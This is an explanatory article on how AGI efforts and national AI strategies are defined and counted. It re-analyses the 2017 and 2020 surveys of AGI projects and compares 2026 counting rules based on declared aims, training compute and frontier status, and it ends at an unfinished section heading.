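# AGI development efforts worldwide and the national strategies that shape the race

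## What counts as an AGI effort, and what a national AI strategy is

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence (AI) that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Most AI is narrower. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could do almost nothing but play chess. Several companies now say they want to build AGI, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) and Anthropic (the maker of the Claude models). Governments, above all those of China and the United States, say they want their countries to lead in AI. People often treat these aims as a single "AI race". Whether they belong together depends on what a company means by AGI and what a government commits to in its AI strategy.

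Pei Wang's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), an online introduction that he last revised in February 2026, recounts how AI began with the goal of building thinking machines but turned to specialised problems in the 1970s and 1980s. In the 2000s, a small group of researchers added "general" to the name to distinguish their work from this specialised research. Few of them worked on anything like today's large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT that learn from huge quantities of text, and Wang still objects to treating "AGI" and "language model" as synonyms. He also identifies several meanings of "general", ranging from solving every problem that people can solve to being able to attempt any problem that the machine can represent.

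### One organisation, several answers

The *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) attempts to list every AGI project in the world. It defines AGI as AI that can "reason across a wide range of domains", and adds that an AI can be general without being very sophisticated. OpenAI's Charter sets a much higher bar, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

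ACT-R, a long-running project at Carnegie Mellon University, shows how far apart the two definitions are. Its researchers write software models of human thinking and compare the models' results with those of people doing the same tasks. Fitzgerald and colleagues count it as an active AGI project in their survey. That would be hard to justify under OpenAI's definition, since the project aims to understand human thought, which has little to do with outperforming people at paid work. Conversely, a firm that builds separate programs for bookkeeping, driving and call centres, hoping to cover most jobs eventually, would arguably qualify under OpenAI's definition but not the survey's, because none of its systems reasons across domains.

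*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It deliberately leaves out economic value, because a product like the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent. To make the definition testable, the paper draws on the psychology of human intelligence and scores ten abilities, including mathematics, working memory, visual processing and speed. Each counts for 10%, and a total of 100% means AGI. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, scored 27%. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience.

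A sum like this lets strong abilities hide a missing one. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a system with 90% overall and zero for memory storage would in effect have amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a different way of combining the ten scores, and the choice of formula matters a great deal. With the geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of the ten scores), for example, a single zero makes the overall score zero, which is what GPT-5 gets. The scheme also grades systems, whereas a survey has to classify organisations. A company that sells an excellent programming assistant and has no interest in hearing or continual learning might be an AGI effort by OpenAI's standard but would not be by this one.

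OpenAI has not kept to one definition either. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* refers to "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", with no mention of economic value. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a press report that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered another test, an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit.

All this became a public quarrel in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and announced the beginning of the "AGI era", as International Business Times reported in *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA, posted that AGI had arrived. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Marcus was right at least about the missing definition, since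 nobody can check the claim without one. Forrester objects that Marcus then argued from a list of ten requirements, several of which look more like superintelligence than AGI.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every domain. The boundary between AGI and superintelligence is unclear. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, point out that a machine with a schoolchild's command of English could memorise all of Wikipedia, so any fully human-level AI would be superhuman in many respects from the start. Many writers also expect AGI to improve its own design and become superintelligent soon afterwards. Companies use both terms. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive still gives the company's mission as AGI, but also warns against a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence (Altman, 2026).

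### Saying, trying and being able to

Counts of AGI efforts can go wrong even when everyone accepts the same definition. An organisation can say that it seeks AGI, do research meant to lead there, or have the people, money and machines to stand some chance of succeeding. Any one of these can be true without the others.

Fitzgerald and colleagues included a project in their main count if it was working towards AGI and had published some visible update within a three-year window. The update did not have to show technical progress, since a project might keep that private. They also found many projects that stated a focus on AGI but showed little other sign of working on it, and they listed those separately.

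For deep learning, however, the survey relied on what groups said about themselves. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on data, underlies today's language models. It already had so many practitioners in 2020 that Fitzgerald and colleagues excluded any group doing only deep learning unless the group explicitly said it was trying to build AGI. They explain this practical rule openly, but it means that two laboratories could run the same experiments and only the one that stated AGI as its goal would be counted.

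Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) faced the same difficulty in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*. They asked experts what "AGI labs" should do about safety, and defined such labs as organisations with the stated goal of building AGI. They then added Microsoft and Meta because both did similar research, such as training very large models. That reason is sensible, but it means their list includes companies that their definition does not cover.

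A project's means are the hardest part to judge from outside. Fitzgerald and colleagues wanted to assess each project's capacity to build AGI but used its size instead, based largely on full-time staff, with about 50 people enough for the top class. They warn that size may be a misleading proxy. Talent, funding, computing power and management also matter, and projects often do not report them. AGI experts also disagree about which technical approaches could work at all, so a large, well-funded project may be pursuing one that cannot.

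### Frontier models and training compute

A frontier model is a general model at or near the highest capability of its time, and a frontier developer is an organisation that trains such models. An organisation qualifies by what its models can do, whatever its goals. The standard rises as more capable models are released, so a developer that doesn't improve its models eventually stops qualifying.

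Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. During training, the model makes a prediction about a piece of data, the computer calculates the error, and the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, are adjusted slightly to reduce that error. This repeats across an enormous body of text and other material. Training compute increases with both the number of parameters and the amount of data.

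Compute limits how many organisations can compete at the frontier, because more capable AI systems have tended to use more of it. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies which found that AI systems' abilities correlate strongly with the compute used for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general data. This correlation doesn't rule out progress through better methods, nor does it prove that more compute will lead to AGI. Still, an organisation that wants to compete at the frontier has to raise the money for compute before it knows how capable the resulting system will be. Levin and Maas quote an estimate of $12 million for the compute that trained GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. By 2026, Altman was describing OpenAI as "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small".

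In 2020, Fitzgerald and colleagues wrote that AGI might come from anywhere with enough research talent and "modest computing resources". That may yet prove true of some undiscovered method, but companies now need far more computing to train frontier models, so a list of frontier developers will be far shorter than a list of AGI projects. The list of AGI projects would include some, such as ACT-R, that don't belong on a list of frontier developers, and it could omit a frontier developer that never spoke of AGI.

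Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days in November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Which model leads depends on the test. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 tops a general index reported in PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, while *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance. After eleven weeks of work at Anthropic, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times and attributes most of the speed-up to the use of AI in that work. Outsiders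 cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### What a national AI strategy contains

A national AI strategy is a government document that sets aims for AI and assigns money, targets or duties to reach them. An aim without any of these, such as leading the world in AI, commits the government to very little. A target adds a number and a date, so that people can later check whether it was met. Money may go to university research, data centres, chip factories or start-ups. A government might also require safety tests before an AI system is released, or impose export controls, which limit the sale of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to other countries.

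A country can aim to lead in AI without aiming to build AGI. In a national strategy, "AI" can cover software that reads X-rays, translates speech or steers drones, and a country could lead in all of these with narrow systems. Fitzgerald and colleagues looked at the best-known government statements of the time, including China's initiative to become a global leader in AI, the reports published under President Obama that the Chinese initiative closely resembled, and remarks by Vladimir Putin. They concluded that none of these was specifically about AGI. Their one example of high-level government interest in AGI was the European Commission's large-scale support for the Human Brain Project, given in the hope that a computer simulation of the brain could revive the European economy.

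In the same year, Levin and Maas also judged that Chinese and American interest was largely in AI below human level. Both judgements predate ChatGPT, so they don't establish what the two governments want now. The distinction behind them still holds, and a reader can apply it to any later strategy by checking whether the document mentions AGI and whether it attaches any money or duty to it. In Chinese documents, even a mention of AGI can be hard to identify, because the usual Chinese term can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI".

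### Three contests that people call a race

Strictly speaking, a race is a competition in which each side speeds up because it believes that arriving first brings a decisive gain. The contest to reach AGI first fits this definition best. Levin and Maas argue that the economic, scientific and military advantages of AGI could mean geopolitical dominance for the first state to have it. They add that the race itself need not start right away, because extra money achieves little while the basic theory is missing. They suggest that the United States could have spent 40% of its national income on nuclear physics in 1932 and probably still have had no bomb by 1935. Money speeds up progress once researchers have broken the problem into engineering tasks that many teams can work on at the same time. The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, and the Apollo moon programme each took about 0.4%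 of American GDP at their peak, which Levin and Maas equate to roughly $80 billion a year in 2020.

States give up little by cooperating while AGI looks distant, but a good deal more once it looks like something a large enough budget could deliver in a few years. In this argument, governments act on how close they believe AGI is, and they can be wrong. Levin and Maas give the example of the American defence research agency DARPA, which spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 on what would now pass for an AGI programme, decades too early. Companies can face similar incentives. In its Charter, OpenAI expresses concern about a late-stage race "without time for adequate safety precautions" and promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI before OpenAI does.

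Diffusion is the spread of AI use across the economy, as distinct from advancing the most capable models. Being first matters much less in diffusion than in advancing those models. A country whose hospitals and factories adopt AI two years after a rival's loses two years of gains but can still catch up, perhaps with models that somebody else paid to develop. Having the best model does not guarantee wide use, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that their AGI score does not directly predict automation or economic diffusion.

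A military lead is relative to a particular opponent at a particular time, and it does not require AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues describe several kinds of AI that they think could arrive before or after AGI. One is "cyberwarfare AI", which could plan and carry out elaborate attacks on power grids or financial systems. Such an advantage might decide a crisis and be gone a year later.

The contests overlap in practice. Advanced chips and data centres are useful in all of them, and a government that accepts Levin and Maas's premise, that AGI would bring both wealth and military dominance, has some reason to treat the contests as one. But a government can spend heavily on AI and talk constantly of winning without being in a race for AGI if it rejects that premise or has never considered it.

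## The 2017 and 2020 surveys that counted AGI projects

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank that studies threats to humanity as a whole, counted 72 projects in 37 countries that were working to build AGI in 2020. This figure is often repeated, including on the institute's *Artificial Intelligence* page.

Seth Baum, the institute's executive director, made the first count alone, identifying 45 projects in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017). He repeated the count three years later with McKenna Fitzgerald and Aaron Boddy, in the survey whose broad definition of AGI included ACT-R. They wanted a count because a theoretical model they cite implies that more competitors make an AGI race more dangerous, and because anyone drafting regulation or a treaty needs to know which countries the work is in.

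### How they searched and sorted

Baum relied mainly on published research. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of his survey lists his sources as 11 technical survey papers, eight years of the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, seven years of proceedings from the AGI conferences, two online lists of projects, and keyword searches in Google and Google Scholar. He also included projects he already knew of and followed up references. Most of these sources lead to people who write papers, who tend to work at universities.

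For the 2020 survey, Fitzgerald and colleagues updated the earlier reading of journals and conference papers and added three sources: Crunchbase, a database of companies that includes many start-ups; GitHub, a website where programmers publish code; and suggestions from readers of the first survey. They collected most of their data between June and September of that year.

The 2020 survey counted projects that had a visible update from 2018 to 2020, and a blog post or a change to a website was enough. Projects that had since closed still counted. The 72 projects include Uber AI Labs, which Uber had shut down during the pandemic, and Brain2Bot, a Nevada company that ran from 2015 to 2019. Fewer than 72 were therefore still running when the survey came out.

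The 2020 survey sorted all the candidates into five groups, and its count of 72 includes only the active AGI projects. A second group held five projects that had been active between 2015 and 2017, had since stopped, and needed new or corrected entries. Another 69 were classed as "other notable projects", a mix of defunct research programmes, work on hardware or safety, and narrow AI at large technology companies. A further 39 advertised an interest in AGI but showed little sign of working on it, including a checkers program whose GitHub page carried an AGI tag. The last group held candidates judged not worth including.

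Fitzgerald and colleagues included pure deep-learning groups only if they declared AGI as their goal. Otherwise, these groups would have dominated the list, and the only finding would have been the unremarkable one that there was a lot of deep learning. Fitzgerald and colleagues acknowledged that if AGI could come from deep learning, the landscape "would look substantially different" from the one they described.

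It was hard in practice to decide which projects counted. They left out Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, because they judged it not focused enough on AGI, although its researchers had worked on AGI with DeepMind. They included Tencent AI Lab, whose website did not mention AGI as a research interest, because Tencent had reported that a program that beat top players of a video game would eventually help it towards AGI. They also searched carefully for AGI work at Alibaba, Amazon, Apple, Intel, Salesforce, Sony and Twitter, and found none.

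For each active project they then recorded seven attributes:

- the type of institution
- whether it published its source code
- any connection to a military
- the country that led it, and any partner countries
- the goals it stated for its AGI
- its engagement with AGI safety
- its size

Most of this information came from what projects wrote about themselves, which may not reveal all their goals. Of the 72 projects, 45 belonged at least partly to for-profit companies, yet only three stated profit as a goal. Fitzgerald and colleagues note that more projects may have been seeking profit than said so. Thirty-eight projects listed benefiting humanity as a goal and 26 listed advancing knowledge, with some listing both.

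### Where the 72 projects were

The United States led 32 of the projects, 13 of them in California. China led five, the United Kingdom four, and Australia, Canada, Russia and Switzerland three each. India led two, fifteen other countries led one each, and two projects had no stated location.

That makes 23 countries. The other 14 were counted only as partners, for which a satellite office was enough. Denmark, Greece, Hungary, Portugal, Slovenia and Spain are included only because they had institutions in the Human Brain Project, a European research consortium. Singapore and Taiwan are included because of one American company, Graphen. So 37 is a fair count of the countries where somebody was involved in an AGI project, but it overstates how many had a project of their own.

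China's five projects were the AI laboratories of Baidu and Tencent, two programmes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and He4o, which a programmer named Jia Xiaogang ran on GitHub. China was a partner in four more. Fitzgerald and colleagues saw a relationship "more cooperative than competitive" because the United States took part in six of these nine. That is weak evidence of cooperation. Baidu's American link was an office in California and Tencent's was an office in Seattle, and a company may open a foreign office to hire a rival's researchers rather than to cooperate with them.

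They also stress that the larger projects were all in the United States or allied countries, which would make it easier to agree on regulation. But two of the four largest were in Switzerland, which is neutral and so has no alliance obliging it to cooperate on AI policy, though it may well do so.

### Companies, militaries and one-person projects

Private companies were at least partly responsible for 39 projects and academic institutions for 15. Six projects had a home in a company listed on the stock market, six in a nonprofit and three in a government body, while seven had no institution behind them. (These add up to 76 because four projects fall under two headings.)

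Nine projects had an identifiable military connection, two were found to have none, and the status of the other 61 could not be determined. The survey counted any military funding or collaboration as a connection. Six of the nine were American university groups, most of which qualified through research grants from bodies such as the Office of Naval Research. The two programmes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences qualified because they had worked with China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences. The clearest military applications were at Cyc and SoarTech. Cyc was a Texan project begun in 1984 whose company had a $25 million contract to analyse terrorism for the US military, and SoarTech was a University of Michigan spin-off that advertised military uses on its website.

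Almost three quarters of the projects were small or small-medium. Thirty were small, with about five full-time staff or fewer, and 23 were small-medium (roughly 5 to 15 people). Another 13 were medium (15 to 30), two were medium-large (30 to 50) and four were large (50 or more). These ranges are approximate because the size classes also reflect funding, publications and outside collaborators.

The total of 72 gives each project equal weight. DeepMind counts as one, and so does NDEYSS, a set of GitHub projects whose creator, known only by a username, hopes it will eventually give rise to "an entire race of beings" living in virtual space or in robot bodies. Fitzgerald and colleagues describe the smallest projects as apparent hobbies that took up less than one person's full working time, while the largest had more than 100 full-time staff. They suggest that a small number of projects may account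 for much of the progress towards AGI, but they did not try to measure progress.

### What the safety codes measure

Fitzgerald and colleagues coded 18 projects as "active" on safety, meaning that the projects had dedicated efforts to address AGI safety problems. They coded 12 as "moderate", for projects that acknowledged such problems without working on them, and four as "dismissive". They found too little information to judge the other 38, more than half of the total.

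They took this as strong evidence of widespread neglect, but allowed that some projects might work on safety without saying so. Silence about safety is weaker evidence of neglect for the smallest projects, because a hobbyist with a few files of unfinished code has little to make safe compared with a laboratory of 100 researchers. Of the four largest projects, DeepMind and OpenAI were active on safety and collaborated on long-term safety research. The positions of Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project could not be determined.

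Projects received the "active" code for different reasons. DeepMind received it for its research with OpenAI, while Cognitive Science & Solutions, a small American company, received it for describing its AI as "Trustworthy", "Explainable", "Reliable" and "Repeatable". FLOWERS, a French robotics group, received it for having studied the safety of robots working around people. Yet Mauhn, a Belgian company whose motto declares a focus on "ethics and safety", was coded only as moderate. The company Susaro was coded as active because its website promised an unprecedented degree of built-in safety, even though its leader, Richard Loosemore, had dismissed a whole class of AGI doomsday scenarios as logically incoherent.

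One of the survey's main conclusions, that academic projects in particular have done relatively little about safety, also looks doubtful when the entries are added up. Fitzgerald and colleagues coded four of the 13 purely academic projects (31%) as active on safety, against nine of the 42 purely corporate ones (21%). Adding the moderate projects reverses the order, with 38% of the academic projects and 45% of the corporate ones at least acknowledging the issue. The groups are so small that recoding one or two projects could close either gap. The survey's comparison of goals is better supported. Eleven of the 20 projects that aimed only to benefit humanity were active or moderate on safety, against four of the 11 that aimed only to advance knowledge.

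These counts don't measure how much money, staff or computing power projects put into safety, or how much delay they accepted for it. At most 18 projects had publicly shown anything that counted as a dedicated safety effort, and for several of them it was a few lines on a website.

### Why 45 became 72

On the published totals, the number of AGI projects rose by 60% in three years. Almost all of that rise came from better searching.

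Of the 45 projects in Baum's 2017 survey, 12 had ended by 2020, which left 33. Fitzgerald and colleagues added 39 that were not in that survey, for a total of 72. However, 24 of those 39 had already existed in 2017. Fitzgerald's team also found a small project called BasicAI that was active in 2017 but had stopped by 2020. The corrected total for 2017 is therefore 45 + 24 + 1 = 70, so the number of projects grew by about 3% by 2020. In that time, 13 projects ended and 15 began.

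A second calculation gives a similar result. Of the 39 projects added in 2020, 14 came from Crunchbase, 11 from GitHub and one from a reader of the first survey. Baum's original methods would have added only the other 13 to the surviving 33, giving 46 projects in 2020, one more than in 2017.

Even the 3% is not strictly like for like, because six of the 70 projects had no public presence in 2017. Their websites appeared later and showed that they had begun in 2017 or earlier. Fitzgerald and colleagues could add them to the 2017 total in hindsight, but could not add projects that were still hidden in 2020 to that year's total. The number of projects visible at the time rose from 64 in 2017 to 72 in 2020, or about 12%.

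| What is compared | 2017 | 2020 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published totals | 45 | 72 | 60% |
| The 2017 search methods in both years | 45 | 46 | 2% |
| The 2020 search methods in both years | 70 | 72 | 3% |
| The same, visible projects only | 64 | 72 | 12% |

There could also be an error in the other direction, because nobody in 2020 could search Crunchbase and GitHub as they stood in 2017. A project might have disappeared from both before anyone looked for it. The 2020 survey considers this unlikely to have happened often, since the profiles of dead projects tend to stay online.

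The new sources also changed the apparent balance between universities and companies. When Fitzgerald and colleagues applied their own coding rules to Baum's 45 projects, they counted 20 in academia and 11 in private companies. Among the 70 projects they now knew of for 2017, they counted 21 in academia and 32 in private companies. Universities fell from a clear lead to second place because the new search included a database of companies, not because the field had changed.

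Between 2017 and 2020, the number of academic projects fell from 21 to 15, mostly because their leaders retired or moved on to other work. The number of projects at private companies rose from 32 to 39.

Of the 39 projects that Baum had missed, 37 belonged to the two smallest size classes, and the 2020 survey suggests that the first survey may have found all the larger projects. The additions therefore increased the number of known projects by 60%, but the known amount of AGI research by far less.

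### Other sources of error

Fitzgerald and colleagues searched only in English, and they warn that they were especially likely to miss projects working in other languages. They still found a few, including He4o, whose description they read with Google Translate. The restriction matters most for China, where a group could easily publish its plans only in Chinese. The count of five Chinese projects is therefore best read as a minimum, and the real gap with the United States, which had 32, was probably narrower.

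The 2020 survey also used only public information. Six projects had been hidden in 2017, so it estimated that about six more might be hidden in 2020 and called 72 a lower bound. That holds for projects that meet its definition, but a stricter reader could easily get a lower number from the same list by removing hobby projects and those that had already closed.

Some of the 72 projects were not very independent of one another either. Pei Wang leads NARS at Temple University, and one of his research assistants built a variation of it called ANSNA. The survey counts both. Ben Goertzel led both OpenCog and SingularityNET, and SingularityNET used OpenCog's technology. Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project had the same founder and shared a research strategy. Merging these three pairs would leave 69 projects. The survey presents such ties as a hopeful sign of a community that shares goals and might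 cooperate on safety, though it found fewer ties among the newly discovered projects.

Coding the projects also required judgement. The 2020 survey acknowledges that different researchers might interpret the same material differently, and it invites readers to check the entries. It changed 46 data points from the 2017 survey, 22 because the project itself had changed, 18 because of new coding rules, and six to correct errors or oversights. More than half of the revisions therefore didn't reflect changes in the projects. The 2020 survey also moved SingularityNET, which Baum had placed in China, to the Netherlands because of both new rules and new information.

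The report runs to more than 140 pages and contains several small errors. It describes China's partnerships as decreasing to four from three. It classes WILLIAM, a Ukrainian project, as a nonprofit in one place and as a corporate project in another. Leabra, an American project that models the brain, is coded "active" on safety in its own entry, although the introduction to the entries gives "moderate" as the correct code. None of these errors changes the total number of projects, but the lower code for Leabra would leave only three of the 13 academic projects active on safety, about the same share as among the companies.

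### What became of the four largest projects

Two of the four large projects aimed to simulate brains, and both have ended. Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne in Switzerland, began Blue Brain in 2005 to build detailed computer simulations of the mouse brain. It closed at the end of 2024. Markram also founded the Human Brain Project, to which the European Commission committed $1 billion over ten years from 2013. By 2020 it had 140 participating institutions and had been reorganised after prolonged criticism. It finished in 2023.

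Neither project became a developer of general AI. Fitzgerald and colleagues had included both because they treat emulating a brain on a computer as a type of AGI. A complete working simulation of a human brain might count as AGI, but Blue Brain's stated goal was only to simulate a mouse brain.

DeepMind and OpenAI went on to lead the field. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014, and in 2023 merged it with Google Brain, which the survey had left out, to form Google DeepMind. OpenAI set up a capped-profit company in 2019 and took $1 billion from Microsoft to develop AGI. It released ChatGPT in 2022 and was announcing the "AGI era" by September 2026. Anthropic, now one of their main competitors, is missing from the list because it was only founded in 2021.

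The survey used staff numbers as a rough measure of the capacity to build AGI, which singled out two future leaders and two projects that left the field. All four had people and money, but they differed in technical approach, which the survey had not tried to assess. DeepMind and OpenAI both relied on deep learning, where, as the authors had feared, most of the important work took place.

### Was any government pursuing AGI?

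Fitzgerald and colleagues inferred from the lack of large government projects that "no government is aggressively pursuing AGI for its strategic advantage". They therefore expected governments to regulate private research more than drive it.

Much of the surveys' evidence supports this. Only two projects belonged wholly to a government, both at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and neither was large. Eight of the nine projects with military connections stated that they wanted to advance knowledge, which suggests that the researchers were setting the goals and the military was only providing some of the funding. Singapore's main defence research agency had an AGI project in 2017, but the project appears to have stopped when its leader left. A government that expected a decisive advantage from AGI would probably have replaced him.

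Part of the result, though, depends on how the authors classified institutions. They classified each project by its host, not its funder, so the Human Brain Project counts as academic despite its $1 billion of public money. That project's rules restricted it to civil purposes, so it does not refute their inference, but it does show that public money played a bigger role than the count of three government projects would indicate. The authors acknowledge this and list Baidu among the projects that received government funds.

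Secret programmes are a more obvious gap, which Fitzgerald and colleagues discuss. A military that hoped to gain a strategic lead from AGI would have good reason to hide its programme, and a search of public websites in English would be unlikely to find it. They mention two DARPA programmes that could be early steps towards AGI, although DARPA described neither as such. Their survey is therefore decent evidence against a large open programme but very little against a classified one.

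The rule on deep learning creates a further gap, unrelated to secrecy. If a government had openly paid for large deep-learning models, the survey would have left them out unless the group building them said it was seeking AGI. The evidence supports a narrower claim than the survey's conclusion: in 2020, the survey found no government openly running a large project that the government described as an attempt to build AGI.

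## Counting AGI developers in 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2020 survey of 72 AGI projects. *AGI Projects Survey* (2025) has the closest name, but it is a web page on which the GitHub user kagvi13 describes some "key emerging" projects, such as SingularityNET and OpenCog Hyperon, a rewrite of OpenCog. A current count has to come from a list made for another purpose, such as enforcing a law or selling data to investors. These lists range from five organisations to more than 520.

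### Five rules applied to fifteen organisations

The table below applies five counting rules to the same fifteen organisations, which include the best-known developers and some hard cases.

- Rule (a): the organisation says that it seeks AGI or superintelligence. Aguirre, in *Who’s Involved?*, names eight companies that he says have declared an intention to build AGI. Anthony Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI.
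- Rule (b): it has trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI, had identified 33 such models by June 2025.
- Rule (c): its best model is close to the leading one. Nobody has settled how close is close enough, so the table uses a rough substitute, the five developers covered in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which describes them as among the world's top frontier developers.
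- Rule (d): it belongs to a class defined by law. The European Union (EU) places extra duties on makers of the most advanced models, but no official list of them seems to be public. The table shows instead who has signed the voluntary code described in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.
- Rule (e): a market database lists it. Javaheri (2024), in *AGI Research*, describes a category of 74 companies at PitchBook, which sells investment data. The table shows the ones he names.

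| Organisation | (a) Declares AGI aim | (b) Above 10²⁵ FLOP | (c) Epoch's top five | (d) Signed EU code | (e) Named by PitchBook |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google (DeepMind) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | One chapter | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Microsoft | No | No | No | Yes | No |
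| NVIDIA | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Databricks | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Safe Superintelligence | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Mistral AI | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Alibaba | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| ByteDance | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Moonshot AI | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Zhipu AI | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Total | 8 | 9 | 5 | 6 | 8 |

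A "no" means only that the source does not list the organisation, and the sources date from 2024 to 2026. The totals are fairly close, but the organisations counted differ greatly from rule to rule. Rules (a) and (e) each give eight organisations, only four of which are the same. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI meet all five rules, while eight of the fifteen organisations meet exactly one.

### Declared aims

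The statements behind Aguirre's list vary in strength. Elon Musk says xAI's "overarching goal" is to build a good AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, says only that stronger models and more computing will bring the company "closer to achieving AGI". The evidence for Zhipu is a newspaper report that the company saw video generation as a pathway to AGI.

Aguirre includes Anthropic among companies that have "explicitly stated" their intention to build AGI, but notes that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, dislikes the term and has not explicitly said that he wants to build it. Amodei instead talks of "powerful AI", by which he means something that many people would call AGI. A count that required an explicit statement would therefore exclude Anthropic because of its vocabulary, even though its models compete to be the most capable.

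The list also omits Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that aims to build superintelligence. It is out of date too, since its newest models, such as GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are from early 2025.

The opposite error is to include people who say they want to build AGI but have little chance of doing so. Aguirre avoids this by counting only companies with well-known models. Without this limit, his rule would also include kagvi13's projects and most of the hobbyists in the 2020 survey.

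### Training compute

A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, or ten trillion trillion operations, is about half the compute Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4. Epoch's 33 models came from 12 developers. OpenAI made eight of them, Google six and Anthropic five. Meta, xAI, Mistral, Zhipu and Inflection made two each, and ByteDance, Huawei, NVIDIA and the oil company Saudi Aramco made one each.

The count includes Aramco, which few people would call an AGI developer, and Inflection, a doubtful entry because Microsoft hired most of its staff in 2024. It also omits DeepSeek and Alibaba. Epoch puts Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the threshold, and DeepSeek-V2 at about a tenth of it. The threshold therefore excludes developers that get good results with less compute.

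The estimates are also rough. Where a developer has published a model's size and the amount of training data, or the hardware and how long it ran, Epoch calculates the compute from those. Otherwise it estimates it from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, Epoch fits a curve to models whose compute is known and uses it to find the compute that matches the new model's score. It then takes the median across benchmarks.

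Epoch tested the method on models whose compute it already knew, and the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for Qwen-2.5 72B was 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, on the wrong side of the threshold. Epoch rates nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision, and none of the nine is for a model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. It also lists 22 models that it believes fall below the threshold but cannot rule out.

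Moving the threshold changes the result far more than any of these errors. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the count would fall from twelve developers to two. Of the models with a numerical estimate, only xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 would remain, and Epoch calls the estimate for Claude Opus 4 speculative. A lower threshold brings in many more countries. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* counts 45 "large-scale" models from the EU and 41 from the United Kingdom, whereas Mistral was the only EU company above 10²⁵.

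A fixed threshold also covers more models every year as computing gets cheaper. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected ten models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. Using a different method, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimates the world's total stock of AI computing and divides it among models of different sizes according to past trends. It forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶. The number of developers could grow much more slowly than the number of models if the same companies keep training most of them.

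### Distance from the leader

Capability is closer to what most people mean by the frontier. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score, so a count could include every developer whose best model scores within, say, ten points of the top model.

Suppose that four developers score 160, 155, 149 and 140. Two of them are within ten points of the leader, counting the leader itself, and three are within twelve. If the leader then releases a model that scores 170, only the leader meets the ten-point rule, even though the other developers' scores haven't changed. The count depends on the index used, and it can change within a week because developers release their models at different times.

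The substitute measure in the table, computing use, is steadier but cruder. Epoch AI estimates it for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (which it now lists as SpaceXAI), all of which are American or American-owned. A count based on computing could easily include a company with a huge stock of chips but mediocre models, and leave out a Chinese developer whose models are nearly as good as the leader's.

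### Legal classes

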